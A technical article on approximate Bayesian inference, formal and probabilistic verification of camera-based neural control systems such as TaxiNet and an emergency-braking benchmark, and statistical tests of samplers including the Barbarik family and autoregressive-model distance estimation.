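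*AutoBayes* (Smithe and Perin, 2025) calls parallel composition "lossy" for this reason. For the usual entropy-based loss function, it measures what is lost by the mutual information, a standard measure of dependence. An engineer can avoid this loss by inverting both detectors together, with one network that receives the joint prior. That network is larger and has to be retrained if either detector changes. The networks that accept a separate histogram for each unknown cannot represent the shared bearing.

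### How approximation errors add up

Real inference networks compute approximate inverses. Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, writes that composing approximate inverses gives approximately the inverse of the whole. Making this precise requires a measure of error and a rule for combining errors. A statistical game is a Bayesian lens with a loss function that depends on the prior and the observation. One possible loss is the KL divergence D_KL(q ‖ p), where q is the network's output distribution and p is the distribution given by the exact inverse.

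Call the network that infers the evening condition from the alarm the evening network, and the one that infers the morning condition from the evening condition the morning network. For a given observation z, the KL chain rule is

total error = error of the evening network at z + average error of the morning network

The average is over evening conditions, weighted by the probabilities that the evening network outputs for z. Suppose the alarm sounds and the evening network gives a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.90 that the machine is worn, because it was trained with the wrong prior. Its error is 0.164 nats. Suppose also that the morning network gives 0.60 instead of 0.75 for a machine that is worn in the evening, an error of 0.054 nats, and is exact for an intact one. The morning network's average error is then 0.69 × 0.054 = 0.037 nats, and the total error is 0.20 nats.

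This total is for the joint distribution of the morning and evening conditions. Smithe (2023), in *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games*, notes that the equation does not hold in general when ordinary composition averages out the middle variable. The paper therefore defines a form of composition that keeps a copy of each middle variable. Discarding the copy cannot increase a KL divergence, so the sum is still an upper bound. In the example, the error for the morning condition alone is 0.14.

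The error in the final output can be zero when both networks are wrong. If the morning network gave 0.975 instead of 0.75, the two networks together would output 0.69 × 0.975 = 0.675 after an alarm, which is exactly right, but the error in the joint distribution would be 0.30 nats. An engineer who tested only the final output after alarms would find nothing wrong. Replacing the evening network with an exact one would then make the final output worse.

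### Inputs outside the training data

The chain rule averages the morning network's error over the inputs it receives for one observation. An ordinary test averages the error over inputs typical under the prior, and the two averages can be very different.

Suppose that one machine in 10,000 is cracked by the evening, and that only cracked machines make a grinding noise. A cracked machine was worn in the morning with probability 0.99, but the morning network, whose 5,000 training examples happen to include no cracked machine, outputs 0.01. This error of 4.5 nats adds only 0.00045 nats to the average error in a test because cracked machines are so rare. When the microphone picks up a grinding noise, the evening network correctly reports a crack, so its own error is zero and the total error is 4.5 nats. The chain rule still holds, but it requires the morning network's average error over machines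 that make this noise, whereas the test averaged over all machines.

An impossible input causes a different problem. If the evening network puts 1 per cent of its probability on a blank record, which the model never produces, the KL divergence is infinite. There is also no correct output to compare with the morning network's response to a blank record. Training does not determine that response either, because its guarantee covers only data sets "the prior can produce" (*Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, 2026).

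Networks like DINGO minimise the KL divergence in the opposite order, with the exact posterior first. The chain rule also holds in that order, but the average is over the evening conditions that the exact inverse would supply. Across the observations that the model predicts, these conditions have the same distribution as the morning network's training inputs. The average errors of the two networks therefore sum to the average error of the whole inference, and a 1 per cent chance of a blank adds only about 0.01 nats. This guarantee holds only on average over observations, not for a rare one such as a grinding noise.

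### From the calculus to trained networks

Computing the KL loss requires the exact inverse, which is what the engineer lacks. Practitioners instead minimise the variational free energy, which equals the KL divergence minus the log-probability of the observation. The exact inverse cancels out of this sum, leaving

free energy = average of [log q(x | y) − log f(y | x) − log π(x)]

where q is the network's distribution and the average is over its samples. For an alarm at a prior of 0.5, the network that outputs 0.69 has a free energy of 0.86. The minimum is 0.69 nats, and the difference of 0.16 is the network's KL error. As with DINGO's training loss, nobody knows the minimum for a realistic model, so the error stays hidden. The formula also needs an explicit density for the forward map, which a sampler such as the microphone network may not supply.

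Smithe and Perin split the free energy into an energy term and an entropy term. The energies of successive stages add, while the entropies combine by a chain rule like the one for KL divergence. A program could therefore assemble the loss for a large model, which researchers now often derive by hand, from the losses of its parts.

Training each part separately on its own loss is harder to justify. The evening network's settings determine which inputs the morning network receives, so they also affect the morning network's loss. Smithe and Perin acknowledge that the gradients of the separate losses do not in general combine into the gradient of the total loss, and they leave implementations to account for the difference.

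A further obstacle is that the theorem requires the prior at every stage, and Smithe and Perin note that computing it takes about as much computation as exact inference. Samples from the prior are easy to draw by running the model forwards, and they are enough to train a network at one fixed prior. But a network that accepts different priors needs a compact description of each one, such as a mean and variance. Most forward maps turn a Gaussian prior into a non-Gaussian one, so the program would have to approximate the prior again at each stage. The KL chain rule does not include the resulting error, because it assumes that every stage receives the correct prior.

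No published work seems to apply Bayesian lenses to large trained networks. Smithe and Perin leave the implementation to future work and illustrate the framework with textbook models, such as mixtures of Gaussians. Variational autoencoders fit the definition of a lens with trainable parameters, but engineers routinely train large ones without using the calculus. The closest working software may come from probabilistic programming, in which users write statistical models as programs. In *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference*, Becker, Lew and colleagues let users write the training objective as a program too, and build the training procedure by transforming that program piece by piece.

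## A camera replaced by a learned stand-in: aircraft taxiing and emergency braking

The inference networks described so far estimate the state of a system without acting on it. In a taxiing aircraft or a car with automatic emergency braking, the estimate determines the next action, and the action changes what the camera records next. Each pass through this loop has four steps:

1. A camera records an image of the current state, such as a car 20 metres from an obstacle and moving at 10 metres per second.
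2. A perception network estimates the state from the image.
3. A controller uses the estimate to choose an action, such as how hard to brake.
4. The dynamics, which are the laws of motion, give the next state.

Engineers can write down the controller and the dynamics, and the perception network is a known function. They have no formula for the camera, because an image depends on the weather, the light and the appearance of the car ahead, as well as its distance. Proving that the car always stops in time means reasoning about every image the camera could record, a set nobody can specify. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead. They replace this with the requirement that it recognise every image a second trained network can generate for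 that distance, which a computer can check.

Such a network is a surrogate for the camera. Other researchers replace both the camera and the perception network with a table of how often the network's estimates are wrong. Work with image generators has mostly produced proofs about sets of possible images, while work with the tables produces failure probabilities.

### Joining an image generator to the controller

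*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a light aircraft that steers itself along a runway at 5 metres per second. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, the angle between its direction and the line. A camera on the wing records the runway, software reduces each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and a perception network estimates the two state variables from those pixels. A fixed linear rule then sets the steering angle from the estimates.

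Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. Its generator takes as input the two state variables and two latents that stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They then fed the generator's output directly into the perception network. The perception network alone has 128 inputs, one per pixel, but the joined network has only the generator's four.

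With so few inputs, a computer can cover all of them:

1. Divide the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 rectangular cells.
2. For each cell, use a neural network verification tool to bound the steering angle. The bounds hold for every state in the cell and every permitted value of the latents, not just for a sample.
3. Combine these bounds with the dynamics to get a box that contains every possible next state. Every cell that the box touches is a possible successor.
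4. Mark the cells that lie off the runway, then mark any cell with a marked successor, and repeat until nothing changes. The aircraft can never leave the runway from an unmarked cell.

The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway if the heading error was reasonably small. It was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn. A separate calculation, which followed the possible successors forwards in time, showed that from anywhere on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

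Both results apply only to the images that the generator can produce. During training, each latent ranged from −1 to 1. The generator produced odd-looking images near the ends of this range, so Katz and colleagues limited the proof to values between −0.8 and 0.8. This leaves out 36 per cent of the latent values used in training.

A generator that produces too few kinds of image makes the proof easier and less relevant. One candidate generator had mode collapse and produced only images of the stretches of runway between the dashes. To detect this, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce, and chose a generator with smaller distances. However, this distance compares pixels, and a small difference in pixels could still change the steering a lot.

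### Why safe states can remain unproved

The box in step 3 is never too small but usually too large, so every unmarked cell is safe in the model, and a marked cell may be safe too. Cai and colleagues identified two reasons the box is too large.

One reason the computed range is too wide is that the method bounds the action separately from the state. Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 metre to either side of a line and the controller always halves its distance from the line. The vehicle ends up within 0.5 metres of the line. But the method ignores how the correction depends on the vehicle's position, so it adds the full range of corrections, −0.5 to 0.5 metres, to the starting range and gets ±1.5 metres.

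The other cause is rounding up to whole cells. In the braking benchmark that Cai and colleagues introduced, a car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 metres per second. They divided these states into 100 × 100 cells, so each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance. The controller acts 20 times a second, and a slow car covers far less than 0.6 metres between actions. The box still touches the neighbouring cell, so in the analysis the car can advance a whole cell at every step until it hits the obstacle. As a result, one-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, even those where the car is almost stationary and 60 metres from the obstacle.

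Cai and colleagues built the dynamics into the joined network and analysed several passes through the loop as one larger network. This keeps the link between state and action and requires less rounding. For the aircraft, the region near the centre line shrank from 661 cells to 240. For the car, analysing three passes at once proved 2,669 cells safe. Another 3,463 cells led to crashes in simulation, and 3,868 remained unresolved.

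The share of cells proved safe is a poor way to compare controllers. When Cai and colleagues slowed the braking controller to five actions a second, the car crashed in simulations from 4.4 per cent more cells. Yet they could prove 6,035 cells safe, up from 2,669, because the car moved further between actions and the rounding mattered less.

### The braking benchmark resolved

In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett's *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* used the same GAN to settle every cell of the grayscale benchmark, about 38 per cent of which had still been open. It verified 6,536 cells and falsified the other 3,464, finding a crash from at least one starting state in each falsified cell.

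More than half of the verified cells needed backward analysis, which starts from a crash and works out which earlier states could lead to it. The method runs the forward analysis until its boxes become too loose, then shows that no state in the last box can reach a crash in the time remaining. The calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that the earlier method had left undecided. The bounds use ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the researchers do not claim that the bounds are sound against rounding errors in the software.

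Perception errors can explain only a small part of the 3,464 falsified cells, which make up 34.6 per cent of all cells. With the benchmark's constants, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so stopping from 30 metres per second takes about 57 metres. From roughly 32 per cent of the starting states, a crash is unavoidable whatever the camera records. A cell also counts as falsified if only a corner of it is unsafe, which raises the total further.

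### Latents with a physical meaning

The latents of a GAN have no units, so an engineer cannot tell which weather or time of day a proof for all latent values between −0.8 and 0.8 covers. Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a different generator, which they call a stochastic world model, for a colour version of the braking benchmark. Its only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and the sun's altitude rescales and shifts the brightness of its features. The training images came from 150 simulated drives, each with the sun at a fixed altitude.

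| | Grayscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | Grayscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells verified | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells falsified | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells open | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

The researchers had so far analysed only three of the open cells in the colour version. They also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one that was easier to verify. Its distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for a network of the original type and size.

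The world model has about 29,000 parameters and the GAN for colour images has 3.86 million, but the world model's pictures were closer to unseen simulator frames. Its typical pixel error was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for the GAN. The comparison somewhat favours the world model, because it received the correct sun altitude for each frame, while the GAN's latents were fixed at the middle of their range.

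Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue for removing the latents. An engineer has no physical basis for choosing the range of a GAN's latents and tends to make it wide, so the verifier must check many images that the camera would never record. Their generator produces exactly one image for each state. On four control problems, it narrowed the computed bounds on the safety margin by a factor of 1.9 to 69 compared with a GAN.

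Part of this gain comes from proving less. A generator with one image per state fixes the weather and the light, so the proof does not cover changes in either. Such a generator is reasonable for a factory camera under constant lighting. On a road, a latent variable such as the sun's altitude keeps the variation in the model and lets the engineer see which conditions the proof covers.

### Possible images and probable images

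A GAN with random latents is a stochastic map from states to images, but none of these proofs uses its probabilities. They treat the generator as a multivalued function, keeping only the set of possible images for each state. If a cell is verified, no latent values in the box lead to a crash, not even unlikely ones. If a cell is falsified, some values do, but the result does not show how likely a crash is.

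Ignoring the probabilities has an advantage, because GANs often produce some kinds of image too rarely. This would distort a failure probability, but a proof about sets requires only that the generator can produce the right images, however rarely.

Cai and colleagues list the braking GAN's four latents as standard Gaussian variables, but their proof covers only a box in which each latent is within ±0.01. Four independent Gaussian draws all fall in that box about four times in a billion, so the proof excludes nearly all the latent values the generator was designed to accept. Akinwande and colleagues kept the same box, so the 6,536 verified cells have the same limitation. Cai and colleagues say that wider latent ranges are among the changes that will require faster methods.

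### Turning a table of errors into a stochastic map

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses TaxiNet without generating images. TaxiNet is a perception network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. For a given state, the camera produces a random image, from which the network estimates the state. Together, the camera and network form a stochastic map from true states to estimated states. If there are only a few states, this map is a small table whose size does not depend on the size of the network or the images.

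They divided the heading into three ranges (straight, left and right) and the position into five bands across the taxiway. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known states and counted how often it gave each answer. Engineers call such a table of counts a confusion matrix. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. Dividing each count by the row total gives the probabilities:

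| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A second table covers position. Păsăreanu and colleagues treated the errors in position and heading as independent, which keeps the model small. They note that a joint table would be more precise. They combined the tables with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random with fixed probabilities. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the centre line.

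The most likely way to leave the taxiway within three moves is through three successive errors. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. TaxiNet often classifies this heading as left, so the controller turns right with probability 0.266. The aircraft is now right of centre and heading right, but TaxiNet recognises that heading only about half the time. With probability 0.199 the controller leaves the heading unchanged, and the aircraft drifts to the far right. With probability 0.172 the controller again fails to turn, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The three probabilities multiply to 0.0091, which is nearly all of the 0.9 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves.

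An engineer could not get this figure from the network's accuracy alone. TaxiNet classifies 70 per cent of headings correctly, and most of its mistakes are harmless. For example, if the aircraft is left of centre and heading straight, the controller should turn right. If TaxiNet wrongly reports that it is on the centre line and heading left, the controller still turns right.

### Confidence intervals and run-time guards

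The probabilities in the table are estimates from a finite number of images. With 7,035 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.304 estimate is about 0.293 to 0.315. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the program FACT to convert the uncertainty in all the entries into a confidence interval for the failure probability. Even after two hours, they could not get beyond the three-move model. By contrast, PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to compute a single failure probability for a model about ten times as long.

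They also left out any transition that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left-heading images as right-heading, so this mistake has probability zero in the model. With that many images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent. Including such transitions hardly changed the interval in the one small case they tried.

To make the system safer, the researchers added a run-time guard, which checks each image before the controller uses TaxiNet's estimate. The guard looks for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied large errors on a separate set of images. If it rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1 per cent, and TaxiNet was more accurate on these. It classified 76 per cent of headings correctly, up from 70. The published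 tables imply these failure probabilities for three moves:

| Failure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Heading more than 35 degrees off | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard helps only if new images differ from the rejected one. The published program allows ten attempts. If each attempt independently fails with probability 0.179, all ten fail about three times in 100 million. But ten pictures taken moments apart show the same taxiway in the same light, so the attempts may be far from independent. If the pictures were effectively identical, all ten would fail 17.9 per cent of the time.

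### When bad light lasts

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The same assumption applies at every step of the Markov chain, where the model draws a new estimate from the table as if the light and weather were also drawn afresh.

Suppose half of all days are dim, and a network misclassifies 41 per cent of images on dim days and 1 per cent on bright ones, for an average of 21 per cent. If a crash requires three mistakes in a row, the averaged table gives the probability of a crash in any three frames as 0.21³, or 0.009. The correct probability is half of 0.41³ plus half of 0.01³, or 0.034, which is nearly four times as high. The averaged table can also give a probability that is too high. If a single mistake in three frames is enough to cause a crash, it gives 0.51 instead of the correct 0.41.

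Proofs about sets of images do not have this problem. In Akinwande and colleagues' model, the sun can take any altitude at every step, even though it stayed fixed during each training drive. The proof therefore covers an approach with low sun throughout, as well as impossible sequences in which the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. This makes the proof cautious, because a cell could fail verification solely because of these jumps, but a verified cell is also safe in steady light.

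Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, kept the probabilities but separated the conditions. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a table for each. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images and 53.87 per cent of dark ones. A scenario is a stretch of 20 steps in one kind of light. The researchers computed the highest failure probability over two scenarios in a row, for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heading straight with probability at least 0.9:

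| Light during the 40 steps | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single table made from all the images. The resulting risk estimate is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct figure for a dark one. If bright and dark days were equally common, the average risk would be at most 0.29, so the single table does not understate it in this case. But an operator who relied on the table would still underestimate the danger in the dark and would have no reason to restrict the system to daylight.

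Each scenario needs only one calculation, which produces a matrix A and a vector b. The entries of A are the probabilities of moving from each starting state to each final state without a failure, and the entries of b are the probabilities of failing. Two scenarios in a row then have

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The aircraft can fail in the first scenario, or survive it and fail in the second. Computing the matrices for bright and dark light took about 80 seconds. An engineer can then combine them in any order almost instantly.

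Sometimes the order is unknown. For this case Watson and colleagues prove a general rule. Suppose a condition on the starting distribution guarantees a failure probability of at most ε in every scenario. Suppose also that the aircraft, if it survives, always satisfies the condition again at the end. Then the failure probability over any k scenarios, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For the bright and dark scenarios, the researchers found a suitable condition with ε = 0.306. The bound is 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five, so it soon becomes uninformative. They say the bound is not tight and the failure probabilities come from very simplified models. With ε = 0.01, the rule also applies to any number of bright scenarios in a row, and the bound for five of them is 0.05.

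The method handles lasting conditions only if an engineer has identified them. Within a dark scenario, the model still draws TaxiNet's errors independently at each step. A wet patch that causes the same mistake in twenty successive images would need its own scenario and test images.

### The missing link to the real camera

All these results apply to a model that contains the stand-in. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Like Katz and colleagues, they also trained and tested their generator only on simulated images, so there is a further gap between the simulator and a real road or runway.

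Researchers can measure the first of these gaps, but a measurement on test cases does not bound the error on other cases. Geng and colleagues ran the control loop twice from each of 20 starting states, once with their generator and once with the original images. On three simple control problems, the paths differed on average by 0.07 to 0.8 per cent of the range of the state. On a braking problem, the difference was 4.45 per cent, only slightly better than the 5.26 per cent for a GAN. A proof that the car stops with a margin smaller than that difference gives little assurance about the original system.

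They also found that accurate pixels do not guarantee accurate paths. On a problem in which a car has to climb a hill, a generator trained only to reproduce images gave paths that differed by 3.05 per cent. Penalising the generator whenever the controller reacted differently to the generated image reduced this to 0.07 per cent, although the pixel error rose slightly. This tailors the generator to one controller, so an engineer who changes the controller has to check the generator again and may have to retrain it.

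In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) replace each probability in a table of error rates with a confidence interval, then compute the lowest probability of safe behaviour for any rates within those intervals. This guarantees, with a stated confidence in the data, that the system is safe with at least a stated probability. Before using the system somewhere new, they collect images there and compute a Bayesian posterior for the new error rates. The share of the posterior that lies inside the original intervals is their confidence that the guarantee still applies.

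Suppose the original interval for one kind of mistake is 0.29 to 0.32, and the network makes 30 such mistakes in 100 images at a new airport. The observed rate is near the middle of the interval, but with a uniform prior only about 26 per cent of the posterior is inside it. With 3,000 mistakes in 10,000 images, the share is about 99 per cent. A low score can therefore mean that conditions have changed or that there are too few images. Because states with few images score low, Peper and colleagues recommend reporting the median score over all states. Up to half of the states can then score lower than the reported figure, possibly including those closest to a crash.

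An engineer could test an image generator in a similar way, by checking whether the controller's responses to real images stay within the bounds used in the proof. If they do for 10,000 images, each from a separate approach, then with 95 per cent confidence the chance of a response outside the bounds is below about 3 in 10,000 per image. A run in the braking benchmark can last for 238 images, so the chance of at least one response outside the bounds could still be 7 per cent. One such response need not cause a crash, but the proof would not cover that run. Other researchers instead start with a contract that specifies how accurate the perception network must be for the loop to be safe.

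## Barbarik and its successors: testing a sampler against a reference distribution

An engineer can count a perception network's mistakes by kind because there are only a few kinds, but many samplers have too many possible outputs for a table of counts. A generator of 70-bit strings, for example, has 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) possible outputs, so a billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. Researchers in distribution testing study what one can still learn from such draws about the sampler's distance from a reference model.

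A test has three parameters, ε, η and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must accept a sampler whose distance from the reference is at most ε and reject one whose distance is at least η. If the distance is between ε and η, either answer is allowed. An identity test has ε = 0, so the only sampler it must accept is one that matches the reference exactly. A tolerant test has ε above 0.

### The cost of allowing small errors

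Suppose the reference is the uniform distribution over k strings, and a faulty sampler produces only half of them. The total variation distance is 0.5, but the tester does not know which half is missing, and every string that appears is permitted. The only clue is that two draws coincide with probability 2/k instead of 1/k. Repeats start to appear after about √k draws, which is 34 billion for 70-bit strings. In a million draws, the chance of any repeat is below one in a billion for both the faulty sampler and a correct one.

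Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, state the general rates. The best identity tests need on the order of √k/η² draws, or 3.4 trillion for 70-bit strings and η = 0.1. But a trained network never matches its reference exactly, so an identity test may reject it for a harmless error. A tolerant test needs, up to a logarithmic factor,

√k/η² + (k/log k) × max(ε/η², (ε/η²)²)

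draws. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this is on the order of 10²⁰. At a billion draws per second, the identity test would take about an hour and the tolerant test more than 3,000 years. Tolerance adds nothing to the order of the cost only when ε is tiny, in this case about 3 parts in 100 billion.

### Comparing two outcomes at a time

These sample counts assume that the tester can only draw ordinary samples from the sampler. With conditional sampling, the tester has more control, because it can choose a set of outcomes and receive a draw from the sampler's distribution restricted to that set. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy*, credit two groups with introducing the idea independently. Both groups showed that if the tester may choose any set, the number of conditional samples needed for an identity test does not depend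 on k.

The faulty sampler shows why. If we draw one string from it and one from the uniform reference, half the time the second is a string the sampler never produces. In that case, when restricted to these two strings, a correct sampler returns each about equally often but the faulty one always returns the first, so twenty draws are enough to tell the two samplers apart.

Chakraborty and Meel turned this idea into a practical test called Barbarik in 2019, but it could only compare a sampler with the uniform distribution. *On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) extended it to other distributions with Barbarik2. Both test constrained samplers, which take a logical formula over yes-or-no variables and a weight for each assignment of values. They should return satisfying assignments with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the weights express a prior and the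 formula encodes an observation, the target distribution is a posterior.

Barbarik2 works in rounds:

1. Draw an assignment a from the sampler under test and an assignment b from a slow sampler known to be correct. If they are the same, go to the next round.
2. Write a new formula that only a and b satisfy. Add twelve extra variables to make it look more like an ordinary formula.
3. Run the sampler under test on the new formula many times and count how often it returns a.
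4. Compare this share with the correct one, which is the weight of a divided by the combined weight of a and b. Reject the sampler if the share is too high.

The test accepts if no round leads to a rejection. Because *a* was drawn from the sampler under test, it is more likely to be an outcome that the sampler produces too often, so the test checks only for shares that are too high.

With the settings that Meel and colleagues used, the test has 14 rounds. If a and b have equal weights, a round takes about 6,200 runs and rejects when the share of a exceeds 0.58. If a should be 1,000 times as likely as b, the correct share is 0.999, and the test has to detect a far smaller difference. The same round would then take about 1.1 billion runs. The bound on the total is therefore

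tilt² / (η(η − 6ε)³)

up to logarithmic factors, where the tilt is the largest ratio between the weights of two satisfying assignments and η is twice the total variation distance. The number of possible outcomes does not appear in the bound.

### What Barbarik2 accepted and rejected

Meel and colleagues tested three samplers on 72 formulas. Only wUniGen comes with a proof that its probabilities are close to the correct ones.

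| Sampler | Accepted | Rejected | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| wUniGen | 35 | 0 | 37, because the sampler could not handle the formula |
| wSTS | 7 | 62 | 3, because the test ran out of time |
| wQuicksampler | 4 | 68 | 0 |

The results match what the proof for wUniGen predicts, but the guarantee behind them is coarse. The test has to accept a sampler only if every probability is within 10 per cent of the correct value, so a sampler that never produces one permitted outcome, however rare, is not covered. The test has to reject a sampler only if the total variation distance is at least 0.8, and even then it may err with probability 0.2. The sampler that omits half the strings is at a distance of 0.5, so the test does not have to reject it, although it would almost certainly do so within a few rounds.

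The rejection guarantee also depends on an assumption called subquery consistency. Barbarik2 runs the sampler on a separate two-solution formula, instead of restricting its output on the original formula, and assumes that a and b appear in the same proportions on both. A sampler that does badly on large formulas but handles two-solution formulas correctly would pass. Nobody knows how to test this assumption. Meel and colleagues take the many rejections as evidence for it, but a rejection directly shows only that the sampler is wrong on the two-solution formula.

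### Barbarik3

In the worst case, the tilt grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Barbarik3, which Pote and Meel (2022) introduced in *On Scalable Testing of Samplers*, avoids this by sorting outcomes into buckets according to their reference probability, so that two outcomes in the same bucket differ by a factor of at most two. It first checks that the sampler puts the right share of its draws into each bucket. It then compares pairs, but only within a bucket. The cost is, up to logarithmic factors,

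√n / (η³(η − 11.6ε)) + n/η²

where η is now the total variation distance itself. In return, the tester must be able to compute the reference probability of any outcome, whereas Barbarik2 needs only the ratio between two of them.

On 87 formulas from practical applications, Barbarik3 finished every test of wSTS, while Barbarik2 finished 16. On a set of artificial problems, Barbarik3 needed about 450 times fewer samples than Barbarik2 to test wSTS and 10 times fewer to test a newer version of wUniGen. Barbarik3 does not always need fewer samples. On one formula with 21 variables, Barbarik2 rejected wSTS after 2,817 samples and Barbarik3 after 58,000. The two testers disagreed on another formula, with 7 variables, where Barbarik2 accepted wSTS after 24 million samples and Barbarik3 rejected it after 30,000.

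Pote and Meel set η to 0.9, so the test only had to reject samplers whose distributions barely overlap the reference. With ε = 0, lowering η to 0.1 would multiply the first term of the query complexity by about 6,600. Barbarik3 still relies on two-solution formulas, and therefore on subquery consistency.

### From pairs to prefixes

Most samplers do not take a logical formula as input, so a tester cannot restrict them to a chosen pair of outcomes. In *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers*, Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) instead test samplers that generate their output one bit at a time and can continue from any given prefix. To estimate the probability of a string, their method goes through each position, fixes the earlier bits, and counts how often the sampler produces the string's next bit. It then multiplies the estimates from all positions.

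These probabilities give the distance between the sampler's distribution q and the reference p:

TV(p, q) = average of max(0, 1 − p(x)/q(x)) over x drawn from q

An estimated distance also provides a tolerant test, because the tester can compare it with a cutoff halfway between ε and η. Estimating the distance with an error of at most e takes about n²/e⁴ conditional samples.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied the method to three samplers that should draw uniformly from all orderings consistent with given constraints. On a problem with 41 bits, each test took 46 to 48 million samples, and the estimated distances were 0.33, 0.15 and 0.15. The guaranteed error was 0.3, so these figures do not prove which sampler is best.

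### What carries over to neural networks

An autoregressive network, such as a language model, generates its output this way, with tokens in place of bits, so conditioning on a prefix requires no assumption like subquery consistency. If the tester can read the next-token probabilities, it can compute q(x) exactly.

Each term in the average above is between 0 and 1, so about 600 draws give the distance to within 0.05 with 90 per cent confidence, however many outputs are possible. For texts of 1,000 tokens, this means reading about 600,000 next-token distributions from each of the two models. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove that no method can improve on the order of this number, n/e², where n is the text length in tokens and e is the allowed error.

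If the tester sees only sampled tokens, the number of samples their method needs rises to about n²K/e², where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next. With K = 20, the same example needs about 8 billion samples. According to Adar (2025), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, estimating the probability of even one n-bit string to within relative error e takes on the order of n²/e² such samples. Kumar and Meel (2023), in *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning*, give an earlier method for comparing two unknown samplers of bit strings, which needs about n³/(η − ε)⁵ samples.

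Price and colleagues developed their method partly to compare programs that run the same trained weights. Because the returned probabilities vary slightly between calls, the method averages over repeated calls. The estimated distance then fell to the noise level for one pair of attention implementations, but settled at a positive value for another, so the same weights were producing two different stochastic maps in that second pair.

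A normalizing flow also provides q(x), so the formula would detect a missing energy well if the normalized density p were known. The flow that never samples the right-hand well has q(x) = 2p(x) everywhere in the left one, so every term is 0.5, which is the correct distance. For most molecules, however, the normalizing constant Z is unknown, so p(x) cannot be computed.

Some samplers can redraw one variable while the others stay fixed, as Extropic's simulated chips do. Gay and colleagues give an efficient identity test for such samplers. It works if the reference is a distribution in which local differences add up to reveal global ones, or a mixture of a few such distributions. Redrawing single variables reveals little about the proportions of well-separated clusters, so for mixtures the method also needs enough ordinary samples to check how often each component appears. If the sampler stops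 before it has settled, the redraws follow the distribution it would eventually reach, which may differ from the one it outputs.

A GAN produces its whole output at once and provides neither a density nor conditional samples. The runway generator takes the aircraft's position as an input, but fixing an input does not restrict the output to a chosen set. The tester could discard every draw outside the set, but if the set is a pair of 70-bit strings, it would almost never draw either one.

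| Network | What the tester can use | What it can test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, probabilities visible | Next-token probabilities | Distance | n/e² queries |
| Autoregressive, samples only | Next tokens after any prefix | Distance | n²K/e² samples |
| Normalizing flow | Density of each output | Distance, if the reference is normalized | 1/e² draws |
| Sampler that redraws single variables | Redraws and complete outputs | Identity, for some references | n/η samples, with η a KL divergence |
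| GAN with k possible outputs | Complete outputs only | Identity | √k/η² draws |
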